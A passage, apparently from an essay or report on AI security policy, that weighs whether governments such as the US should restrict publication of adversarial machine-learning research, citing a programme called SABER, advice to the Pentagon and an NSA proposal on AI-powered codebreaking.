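Governments could restrict information about particular systems without restricting research on attacks in general. Zhang and colleagues recommended this approach to the Pentagon, advising it to keep information about its AI systems, especially the models' parameters and training data, from adversaries so that an enemy would have to spend more on an attack. SABER's secrecy terms go further by also requiring contractors to get permission to publish general methods.

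The NSA is considering a recent proposal to require clearances and early review for a whole area of research, AI-powered codebreaking. The proposal concerns cryptography, so it is only an analogy for machine learning. A similar rule would be less useful there because defenders have no safe replacement to switch to and would need the details it withheld.

A similar rule for machine learning that applied only in the United States wouldn't have stopped researchers abroad from publishing work such as Tencent's attacks on Tesla's software or Yan and colleagues' camouflage. But it would have applied to many of the people who showed that published defenses didn't work, including Carlini, Wagner and Athalye, who were all at American universities at the time.
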